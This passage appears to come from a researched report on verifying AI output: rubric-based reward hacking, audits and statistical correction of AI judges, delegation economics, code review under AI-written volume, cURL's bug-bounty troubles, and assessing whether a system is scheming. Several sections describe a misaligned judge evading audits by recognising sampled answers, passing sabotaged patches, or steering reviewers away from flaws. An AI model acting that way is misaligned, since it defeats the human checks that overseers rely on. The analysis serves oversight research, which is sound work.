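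Penalty items written by models may also add little. When Gunjal and colleagues removed these items from their training rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that writing a useful penalty requires anticipating the errors a model will make, which often takes human expertise.

Rubric writers may also drop the parts of a judgment that are hardest to state. *FinResearchBench II* recommends keeping items on which all three models in its panel agree. The models split on 616 of the test items, and the human analysts also split on 60.2% of those. Dropping such items makes scores more consistent, but it could remove much of what distinguishes a good report from an adequate one. In *FrontierFinance*, graders rarely disagreed about whether the numbers were correct, but they did disagree about whether a financial model was easy to verify and maintain, which may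 matter more to the person who uses it.

### Training a model against a rubric

Developers can use a rubric's score as the reward in training, which lets them train on tasks that have no answer key. Gunjal and colleagues did this with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. For comparison, they trained the same model with a judge's overall rating from 1 to 10 as the reward. The rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, and up to 7% higher on a set of multiple-choice science questions.

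GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so part of the 31% may reflect that judge's scoring biases. The gain on the multiple-choice questions is much smaller, but it is harder to explain this way because those questions have an answer key. Rubrics can be useful even where an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise spurious reasoning steps, which a check on the final answer would miss.

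In a later study, Mahmoud and colleagues tried to separate real improvement from reward hacking. They trained the same kind of model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, then had a panel of three frontier models regrade the results. By the panel's standard, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of medical items and 19.8% of science items before training, compared with about 5% for the stronger judge.

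As training went on, the whole panel rejected a growing share of the items that the weak judge had just begun to credit. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

The judges made mostly the same kinds of mistakes. They passed items that required two things when the response had only one, credited responses with claims they never stated, and accepted text that was merely on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in similar proportions.

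A better judge did not fix the other problem, an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% when it did not. This may be because training raised completeness by 1.07 points on the panel's seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model's responses were longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones.

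The evidence that the responses got worse also comes from AI judges, and Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may share blind spots with the judges it was checking. They also trained each model only once. Still, the model did what the rubric rewarded, since most of the weight encouraged adding content and almost none discouraged adding false content.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Training can raise the score by raising the bias while true quality stays the same or falls. As in answer matching, noise does less harm because the model can't reproduce it.

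Researchers have tried several remedies besides a stronger judge:

- Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model never has a fixed list to aim at. Removing 30% to 50% of the items worked best.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing the defects in a rubric before training starts.
- Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop. They had the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without it. In every run, this gap was at its narrowest within 100 training steps of the point at which the panel's scores peaked.

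Randomly removing items from a rubric makes it harder to exploit, but anything that no item mentions still goes unscored. Repairing the rubric can fix this if someone or something finds the omission.

### What a random audit can detect

An expert who reads a whole answer can notice an error that nobody thought to put on a list, such as the potassium. The drawback is that the expert reads only a few answers. Suppose a proportion q of a judge's verdicts are wrong, and an expert checks k verdicts chosen at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − q of landing on a correct verdict, so all k do with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

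1 − (1 − q)^k.

If 5% of a judge's verdicts are wrong, checking 59 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The table shows how this chance changes as errors become rarer, for a judge that has given 10,000 verdicts.

| Wrong verdicts among 10,000 | Chance that 59 checks find one | Chance that 300 checks find one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 100 | 45% | 95% |
| 10 | 6% | 26% |
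| 1 | 0.6% | 3% |

If an expert checks 300 of 10,000 verdicts and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would have produced at least one error in the sample 95% of the time. But almost 100 of the 10,000 verdicts could still be wrong. If only one is wrong, a sample of 300 will miss it 97% of the time, and the expert would have to check 9,500 verdicts to have a 95% chance of finding it.

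A sample audit puts an upper bound on a judge's error rate, but it gives little protection against a rare error that a misaligned judge chooses to make, such as approving one sabotaged patch.

An expert can improve the odds by checking a larger share of the answers that could do serious damage. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 answers are in this group, and the expert checks 150 of them and 150 of the rest. The expert now has a 30% chance of finding a single bad verdict among the 500, instead of 3%. This helps only if people can tell in advance which answers are dangerous.

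In one audit for *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on the care of patients with a cancer of the nose and throat, physicians deliberately included items on which AI judges disagreed or that affected patients' safety. Such an audit is good for finding errors, but its raw error rate doesn't apply to ordinary answers. To estimate the overall rate, an auditor has to give less weight to the groups that the sample overrepresents. *NPCBench* analyses this targeted audit separately from a broader one with 1,013 items. Those items come from only 54 responses to six patient cases, so they provide less information about new cases than 1,013 unrelated items would.

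Even a properly random audit can measure the wrong thing. In *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), which presents a finance benchmark, three professionals reviewed a random 10% of the judged answers in each of 21 tasks. The paper reports Cohen's kappa values of 0.64 to 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These values measure how much the professionals agreed with one another rather than with the judge. Kappa would also be high if all three agreed that the judge was usually wrong.

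*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* distinguishes oversight that covers too few actions from oversight that comes too late. If a team merges patches on Monday and audits them on Friday, the audit can help it repair the code and improve the judge, but any bad patch will already have been running for four days.

### Correcting a judge with a small expert sample

Audits are better suited to estimating how good a large set of answers is. Suppose an AI judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains, this figure is generally biased, because the judge's false accepts and false rejects rarely cancel out. An expert therefore labels 200 of the answers, chosen at random, with these results:

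| | Expert: correct | Expert: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 136 | 24 | 160 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The judge wrongly accepted 24 of the 200 answers (12%) and wrongly rejected 4 (2%), so it overstated the share of correct answers by 10 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's 80% gives a corrected rate of 70%.

This is a simple case of *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced as a way to combine a few reliable labels with many predictions from a model. For an average, the formula given in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) amounts to

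corrected rate = judge's average over all answers + average of (expert label − judge's verdict) over the audited answers,

where 1 stands for correct and 0 for wrong. The difference in brackets is −1 for a false accept, +1 for a false reject and 0 when the two agree. Here its average is (4 − 24)/200 = −0.10.

Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 200 audited answers, since the judge's average covers 10,000. The difference is non-zero for 14% of the audited answers, so its variance is 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13. The standard error of its average is the square root of 0.13/200, or about 2.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side, so it is 70% plus or minus about 5 points.

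The expert labels alone also give 70%, since 140 of the 200 answers were correct. But their variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the interval is plus or minus about 6 points. The expert would need roughly 315 labels to match the precision achieved with the judge, so using the judge saved about 115 labels. That gain is modest but useful when expert time is expensive. With a much better judge, one that wrongly accepted 2% and wrongly rejected 2%, the interval would be plus or minus about 3 points.

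*PPI++* (2023) points out that when the judge's predictions are inaccurate, the original method can give a wider interval than the labels alone. Suppose the judge wrongly accepted 20% and wrongly rejected 10%. The corrected rate would still be 70%, but the interval would widen to about 7.5 points either side. To address this, *PPI++* multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor calculated from the data. Here the factor would be about a quarter, and the interval would be slightly narrower than the one from the labels alone.

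Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. This is valuable when the judge may be misaligned. If the sample is sound, the judge's wrong verdicts can widen the interval, but they can't bias the estimate in the direction the judge favours.

A developer can use the corrected rate to compare two models or to decide whether the judge is good enough for a task, but the rate doesn't show whether a particular accepted answer is right. About 1,200 of the 8,000 accepted answers are wrong, and the audit has identified only 24 of them.

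### What the correction assumes

The audited answers have to be a random sample of the set that the estimate describes. An expert who skips the answers that take longest to check will probably miss many of the judge's errors, and the correction will be too small. A correction can also be wrong when developers reuse it on another model. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of the answers from each of two models. It wrongly accepts 12% of all answers from the first and 18% from the second, and wrongly rejects 2% from each. The true rates are 70% and 64%, but applying the first model's correction to both would put both at 70%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that developers need to justify sharing a correction between models, and warns that even a modest leftover bias can produce a false winner when two models are close.

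Training has a similar effect because it changes the answers the judge grades. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak judge's mistakes became more common among newly credited items as the model learned. A correction measured before training would have been out of date by the end, so developers need a new sample from the current model.

The judge must also be unable to tell which answers the expert will audit. The safest procedure is to record all the verdicts first, then choose the sample with random numbers that the judge never sees. If a misaligned judge could recognise the 200 audited answers, it could judge those accurately and still accept bad answers elsewhere. The expert would find no errors, the correction would be zero, and the estimate would be 80%, plus or minus less than one point, when the true figure was 70%.

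Finally, the experts have to be right. If they wrongly accept 5% of answers and never wrongly reject any, the corrected rate will be 5 points too high, and the interval won't reflect the error. Small samples make it hard to check the experts, just as they make it hard to check the judge. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI systems that write medical notes, compared a physician's ratings of the seriousness of 20 facts with those of two AI graders. They agreed on 14, or 70%, but the 95% interval runs from 48% to 86%. The physician had also written the rating scale.

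Experts also disagree with each other. In HealthBench, at least two physicians graded each of 29,511 cases, and they disagreed on 22.5% of them. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their marks, so replacing the strictest and most lenient physicians would change little. About 82% of the variation was specific to the case. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Auditors can therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by giving experts fuller information, but missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of it.

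When experts disagree, an auditor can tell that some labels must be wrong or debatable. But if the experts all make the same mistake, their labels agree, and the corrected rate includes the mistake.

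## What verification costs and how the cost moves the line

*Verification cost* is the time, money and expertise it takes to check an answer to a given reliability. An expert who labels 200 answers to correct an AI judge has less time for other work, and so does a programmer who stops to confirm a crash. If the cost is high enough, people will leave an answer unchecked even when they could check it.

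### Working by hand, delegating and checking

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how carefully to check the result. The worker chooses d, the probability of handing over the task, and s, the effort spent checking, both between 0 and 1. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task by hand. The chance of catching an error, φ(s), is zero without effort and grows more and more slowly as effort rises.

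The task can succeed in three ways. The worker does it by hand and gets it right, the AI gets it right, or the worker catches the AI's error and then redoes the task correctly. If a person working by hand succeeds with probability p and the AI with probability m,

success = (1 − d)p + dm + d(1 − m)φ(s)p

Doing the task by hand costs the worker C, and checking costs V(s). If the AI's own work costs nothing,

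cost = (1 − d)C + d[V(s) + (1 − m)φ(s)C]

where the last term is the cost of redoing tasks in which the worker found an error.

In the default example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, and checking costs s. The chance of catching an error is φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is the worker's checking ability. A worker with α = 1 who makes the maximum effort catches two-thirds of the AI's errors. Suppose doing the task by hand costs 2.5. Doing it by hand is then worth 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0 to the worker, and delegating without any checks is worth 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1. The worker does better by delegating, even though the AI fails more often, because the extra failures reduce the expected payoff by 1.4 and the saved effort is worth 2.5.

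Checking adds to this gain only if the checker catches errors at a high enough rate. Turning a failure into a success is worth 8 + 6 = 14, and a worker who redoes the task succeeds 75% of the time at a cost of 2.5, so catching an error is worth 0.75 × 14 − 2.5 = 8. The AI makes an error 35% of the time, so checking is worth 0.35 × 8 × φ(s), or 2.8φ(s), before its cost. The first small amount of effort catches errors at a rate of 2α per unit, so it is worthwhile only if 2.8 × 2α is more than 1, which requires α above about 0.18. A less able checker, who would catch only about a quarter of the errors even at maximum effort, does best by not checking.

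For a worker with α = 1, the best effort is where the marginal benefit of checking equals its marginal cost, which is when (1 + 2s)² = 5.6, or s ≈ 0.68. The worker then catches 58% of the AI's errors, and success rises to 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.58 × 0.75, or about 0.80, which is higher than either the worker or the AI achieves alone.

A worker delegates either everything or nothing. For a given amount of checking, success and cost both change in proportion to how much the worker delegates, so each extra percentage point is worth the same, and if one is worth delegating, all are. Small differences between workers can therefore lead to very different behaviour. A poor checker whose cost of working by hand is 1.41 delegates everything and succeeds 65% of the time, while one whose cost is 1.39 delegates nothing and succeeds 75% of the time.

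A small change in α can also make the amount of checking jump. A fast worker, for whom the task costs only 1, does it by hand if α is 0.35, but delegates everything if α is 0.36 and puts about three-quarters of the maximum effort into checking. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that grows with the amount of delegation, some workers delegated part of the time and the change became more gradual, but the same three patterns of behaviour remained.

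### When the institution bears the loss

The employer, which Huang and colleagues call the institution, usually has more at stake than the worker. In the default example it gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and bears 30% of the worker's costs. The table shows what each side gets when the task costs 2.5 to do by hand and the worker chooses the effort that suits them best.

| What the worker does | Checking effort | Success | Value to the worker | Value to the institution |
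|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | – | 0.75 | 2.00 | 6.75 |
| Delegates, α below 0.18 | 0 | 0.65 | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| Delegates, α = 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 3.17 | 5.81 |
| Delegates, α = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 3.55 | 7.34 |
| Delegates, α = 1 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 4.03 | 8.48 |

All of these workers prefer to delegate, but the institution benefits only if α is above about 0.37. Between 0.18 and 0.37, the worker checks, but not enough to make up for the AI's errors. If the institution could set the effort, it would ask for the maximum, and delegation would then be better than working by hand once α reached about 0.24. The conflict arises mostly because the worker's stakes differ from the institution's. If the worker faced the institution's gains and losses and still bore the full burden of the effort, unchecked delegation would be worth 4.9 and working by hand 5.0, so the worker would no longer be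 tempted to delegate without checking.

Improving the AI or the worker's checking ability can also make the institution worse off. Suppose a worker can't check at all and the task costs them 1.2. With the 65% AI, this worker does the task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the institution buys an AI that succeeds 70% of the time, delegating is worth 3.8 to the worker and working by hand is worth 3.3, so the worker switches and success falls to 70%. Better checking ability can do similar harm. When the fast worker in the earlier example switches to delegating at α = 0.36, success falls from 0.750 to 0.743 and the value to the institution falls from 7.20 to 7.05.

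Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the effects visible, so they don't show how common the effects are. They also fitted the model to data from one of 33 clinicians who read chest X-rays with and without AI. The clinician alone matched the expert labels on 17 of 38 cases (44.7%), the AI alone on 14 (36.8%), and the clinician with the AI on 15 (39.5%). The clinician took about a third less time with the AI. The fit implies that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors, but that estimate depends on a difference of one case.

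### Delegating a judgment instead of a task

The same reasoning applies when the task is an evaluation. The worker is now a reviewer deciding whether a patch is good, and the AI system is a judge. The reviewer can read the patch, accept the judge's verdict, or check the verdict before accepting it.

The work needed to check an AI judge's verdict depends on what the judge supplies. If it attaches a witness, such as a crashing input, the reviewer can confirm the bug in a few seconds. If it only returns "correct", the reviewer may have to read the whole patch, which takes as much work as reviewing it without the judge. The reviewer will then probably either do that work or accept the verdict unchecked.

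Whether to delegate a judgment therefore depends on the reviewer as well as the task. A security expert might check an AI's verdict on a cryptography patch well enough to make delegation worthwhile, while a general programmer might not and would do better to pass the patch to someone else. The reviewer's stakes also matter, because a reviewer who loses little when a bad patch gets through has less reason to check than the users who will run it.

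A limit on checking time can have the same effect as low ability. Suppose a team of reviewers with α = 1 must check twice as many tasks in the same total time, so effort per task falls from 0.68 to 0.34. The success rate falls only from 0.80 to 0.76, because reviewers catch the most errors in the first minutes of a check. But failures more than double, from about 198 in 1,000 tasks to about 487 in 2,000.

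The reviewer's effort also depends on how accurate they think the judge is. If a reviewer with α = 1 believes that a judge is right 80% of the time when the true figure is 65%, the effort they calculate to be best drops from 0.68 to 0.39, and success falls to about 0.77. This is a particular problem with a misaligned judge, because a good record in trials would lead reviewers to check it less.

The model understates the cost of checking because its reviewers never mistake a correct verdict for a wrong one. It also gives every error the same chance of detection. A misaligned judge could choose errors that a particular reviewer is unlikely to notice, and φ would then be much lower for the errors that matter most.

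### Code review when the code arrives faster

Software companies already have to ration their reviewers' time. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output within a year using AI, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) that were merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

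The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then AI tools had written about 90% of its pull requests, according to the company's own labels. The number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level and the number of code reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The table shows how the company's review practice changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end of the study |
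|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra load by approving about twice as many without comment. An approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because a careful reviewer may find nothing to say. But if reviewers had read the additional code as carefully as before, they would probably have commented on more pull requests.

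He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the one or two weeks after merging an AI-written change. The AI reviewers and the company's automatic tests may have done enough to replace the human reviews. Or the measures may be too coarse, since they miss outages, code that is hard to maintain, and bugs nobody has noticed yet. Developers undo a change only after someone finds a problem with it, and fewer people were now reading the code. He and colleagues don't claim to rule out a decline in quality.

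The study covers one company that had unusually generous AI budgets. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides broader evidence from the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. About 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use received a formal review from someone other than the author. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but weighting the results by contributor removes this gap. Among people who run fleets of AI agents, the rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% for this group in early 2024, before agentic coding tools came into use, so the agents can't explain the whole difference.

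Teams may be adopting AI code review because reviewers can't keep up with rising volume. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combines a survey of developers with interviews, suggests this explanation, although its correlations can't establish the cause. In the survey, 89% of respondents said they check whether the AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid, but this doesn't show them what the AI missed.

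### The cURL project's bug reports

The open-source tool cURL, which transfers data over the internet, shows what happens when making a claim takes much less work than checking it. In 2019 the project began paying rewards for reports of security holes, and in total it paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team for between 30 minutes and three hours each. Some of them had only about three hours a week for cURL.

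At that rate a report takes 1.5 to 12 hours of work. In earlier years more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities, so the team spent at most 10 to 80 hours for each real one. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, which raised that to at least 30 to 240 hours. In July of that year Stenberg estimated that about 20% of the reports were obvious AI "slop". Many of the others were also poor, and he suspected that AI had misled their authors too.

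Stenberg tried several remedies, according to LWN, a news site that covers open-source software. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, and after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

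The people who sent these reports were much like the worker who delegates without checking. They could earn a reward if the AI was right and lost almost nothing if it was wrong, while cURL's volunteers had to deal with the mistakes. Stenberg removed the reward. He also considered charging a fee for each report, but decided that the payments would be hard to manage and would put off some people with real findings.

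Pull requests caused the project much less trouble. About 200 automated jobs test each one, and people need not look at it until it passes them all. The jobs filter out most of the bad pull requests using almost no human time, though passing them doesn't guarantee that a pull request is good. A security report is an argument in ordinary language, so someone has to read it. That is why the small team could cope with AI-written code while AI-written security reports were overwhelming it.

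The problem was the reports' poor quality, not simply that AI had helped write them. Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes, according to a news report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. In his slides for the talk *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, Stenberg (2026) also credits AI code review with improving the code that projects merge. Other projects that pay rewards, including Ruby and Node, had seen no similar rise in reports by January 2026, and Stenberg didn't know why cURL had suffered more.

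### Cheap production and expensive checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verification falls much more slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time and experience. As the gap widens, AI systems can do more and more work that people can't afford to check.

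They sort tasks by these two costs. Work that is cheap to automate and affordable to verify is safe to hand over. Work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify is in what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone". Companies still have a reason to deploy AI there, since they keep the savings while other people bear much of the risk. This conflict between company and society is the same as the one between worker and institution in the model by Huang and colleagues.

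The account by Catalini and colleagues fits the early spread of AI in chat, images and short pieces of code, where users can check a result in seconds. It also fits the decline in human review that He and colleagues observed. But Catalini and colleagues also predict a growing hidden debt of unverified work, which would not show up in ordinary measures for some time. The steady quality figures in the study by He and colleagues therefore neither confirm nor refute the prediction. Evidence for it would have to come later, for example from a rise in serious failures in code that nobody had reviewed.

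The claim that human limits hold back verification is also too strong for some tasks. A proof assistant's kernel can check a formal proof that is too long for anyone to read, so people only need to examine the statement and the definitions behind it. The claim applies best to work that still needs a human reader, such as most reports, plans and designs.

Catalini and colleagues warn against closing the gap by having AI check AI, a "tempting shortcut" that creates false confidence because the two systems can have the same blind spots. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 patches, 100 of them bad, and a company's AI judge catches 80% of the bugs its engineers insert as a test. The company would expect 20 bad patches to get through. But if half of the bad patches contain a kind of error that the judge can't detect, it catches none of those 50 and 40 of the others, so 60 get through.

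This warning matters most when the judge supplies only a verdict, because a witness holds up regardless of the judge's blind spots. In Murray's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini recommends that firms expand automation only as fast as they can trust it. Firms could follow this advice more easily if they measured how much of their AI output people had checked.

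### What makes checking cheaper or more expensive

Quick automatic filters help most when they run first, as they do for cURL's pull requests, but they save human time only to the extent that their tests are sound. Developers can also split a large task into parts that are each quick to check.

Authors can do some of the checker's work in advance. A report that quotes its sources by page number takes less time to check than one that doesn't, and a reviewer can judge a comment attached to a particular line of code faster than a general complaint. One developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* goes to the line an AI comment refers to and reaches his or her own conclusion. If users insist on this kind of evidence, most of the effort moves from them to the author or the judge, whose work AI has made easier.

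Checking is also more worthwhile when errors are easy to repair. In the default example, if fixing an error took half as much work as redoing the task, workers would start to check at an α of about 0.15 instead of 0.18. An institution can also pay for checking directly. A reward of 0.2 per unit of effort would lower the threshold to about 0.14, but the institution would have to observe the effort. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a bonus for each review would have rewarded silent approvals as much as careful reading.

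Larger answers, however, take more effort to verify. The median pull request at that company grew from 35 changed lines to 61 as AI use spread. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

Reviewers can reduce their load by letting AI decide what deserves their attention. In the *Level Up!* survey, 25% of developers used AI to choose between changes and 13% to choose between pull requests. This is sensible if the AI is honest and good at spotting risk. A misaligned AI could direct reviewers away from a patch to get it through, so reviewers would also need to pick some patches at random, without the AI's involvement.

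The supply of people who can check may also shrink. Catalini and colleagues point out that experts usually learn to judge work by doing its routine parts, which companies automate first. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Murray cites a fall of about 16% in the employment of younger workers in jobs exposed to AI, though this doesn't show that AI caused the fall or that the remaining workers are learning less. But if fewer programmers spend their first years fixing small bugs, companies may later have fewer senior reviewers who can tell a good patch from one that only looks good.

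## Judgments that no one can reliably check

Experts tend to get some questions wrong however much time they have. A company that runs short of senior reviewers can train or hire more, but that doesn't help with these questions. AI developers hope to delegate some of them too, including whether the next AI system is safe to deploy.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Leike sorts tasks by how clearly people can tell a good answer from a bad one. A *crisp task*, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether an answer meets them. A *fuzzy task*, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and competent experts may disagree. Many tasks fall in between. Leike's examples in his 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* include judging which of two responses is less offensive and whether an AI agent harmed anyone during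 a long series of actions. Developers can usually pay people to answer such questions, but he expects this to stop working as the tasks get harder.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people almost always recognise one correctly. Bowkis and colleagues also count ordinary writing as easy to supervise, because readers can give reliable feedback on it. They call a fuzzy task *hard to supervise* if human judgment about it is systematically wrong.

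Systematic errors are worse than random ones because adding more reviewers doesn't remove them. If each reviewer of a research plan is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others, the majority verdict of nine reviewers is wrong only about 10% of the time. But if the plan has a subtle flaw that 70% of reviewers miss, a majority of nine will miss it about 90% of the time, so the panel does worse than a single reviewer.

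Whole fields have made such errors. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. They could correct the mistake because they could test the idea. Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

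### How people evaluate research

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a precise metric improves | Training a model to predict internet text |
| Normal science | They run experiments, test predictions and sometimes check the mathematics | Biology, physics, most experiments on AI models |
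| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Philosophy, futurism, an overall strategy for AI safety |

He thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science, even though its questions are often fuzzy. Biologists may disagree about whether an experiment was worth doing, but later experiments usually show who was right. The record is weaker where experiments are harder to run. Neuroscientists have limited access to the living brain, and economists often can't run controlled trials. In conceptual research people have only their own reasoning, and disagreements can last for centuries.

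A question that no one can test now may become testable later. Researchers discussed whether an AI system might deceive its trainers long before they had models on which to test the idea. Carlsmith counts research as conceptual only if no one can test it before having to rely on it.

People also judge work by who produced it. A scientist who can't follow every step of a colleague's argument may still know that the colleague is careful and honest. Carlsmith points out that this kind of evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so people have to rely more on examining the work itself. They are weakest at this when the work is conceptual research.

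Carlsmith's optimism about automating research that people can test by experiment has a limit, because he grants that deciding whether an automated researcher is safe is partly a conceptual task. Someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk.

### Why a safety assessment depends on fuzzy judgments

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examine this last task in detail. They consider a plan in which AI agents and human researchers study the next AI system and estimate the probability that it is not *scheming*, meaning that it is not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimated probability is high enough, developers deploy the system, and it helps assess its successor.

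They worry that the agents doing the research could produce a convincing assessment that is wrong. They assume that the agents aren't scheming to sabotage the research, and they set aside the case in which it fails and everyone knows it.

Developers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does, so they have to use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. They might test the system's honesty with prepared questions, look for signs of deception in its internal activity, or study a weaker model deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to decide how much can be inferred about the real system from the result, and no experiment settles that in advance.

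Someone must also combine the results into a single probability and decide which lines of research deserve resources. Even work that looks well defined includes many smaller judgments. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour chooses what to look for, how to build the test, how to interpret an ambiguous response and what to report.

In most fields, later work would expose mistaken judgments, but in AI safety research a mistake might come to light only after developers had deployed a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI agents must get these judgments right the first time, and that training them on human approval can't ensure this because people also approve wrong answers.

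### Ten findings that can fail together

Suppose there are ten findings, any one of which, if correct, would establish that a new system is safe. Each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose the ten findings share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and that all of them are wrong if it is. The chance that all ten are wrong is then at least 5%, which is 500 million times higher than if they failed independently. Each finding can still have a 10% chance of being wrong, as before, if it also fails for its own reasons about 5.3% of the time when the assumption holds. Someone who knew only how reliable each finding was could not tell the two cases apart.

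Ten more findings would lower the chance that all of them are wrong to one in 10^20 if their errors were independent, but that chance would stay at 5% if they all rested on the same assumption. Even a 10% chance that they share such an assumption puts the chance that all of them are wrong at about 0.5%.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that assume the same theory of AI behaviour is correct. Other links between findings are harder to see. The agents may share habits learned in training, the human reviewers may share biases, and the papers may use the same methods. Some findings can be linked as a group even though no two of them are linked as a pair. The links can also change. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at the same time.

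Safety engineers sometimes draw networks that show how pieces of evidence depend on one another, which helps with the dependencies somebody has noticed. An agent could instead pick the few most important papers for people to study, but those people would then have to trust its choice.

### Why errors may be harder to spot in AI research

Human research has all these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect worse from AI research:

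- Developers train models on human approval, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss.
- AI agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
- Agents with the same weights, training data and training methods are likely to make the same errors.
- Agents can produce so much research that its hidden dependencies become too complex to trace.
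- The best arguments about a superhuman system may use concepts that people can't follow.

Training on approval could mislead reviewers about how many errors they miss. Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, so they catch 74 and miss 26. Developers then train the agent until it no longer makes the errors that reviewers caught. Its next papers contain only the 26 errors that reviewers missed, 8 obvious and 18 subtle. Reviewers now catch about 9 and miss about 17. If they assumed that they still caught about three-quarters of errors, they would expect only about three to remain.

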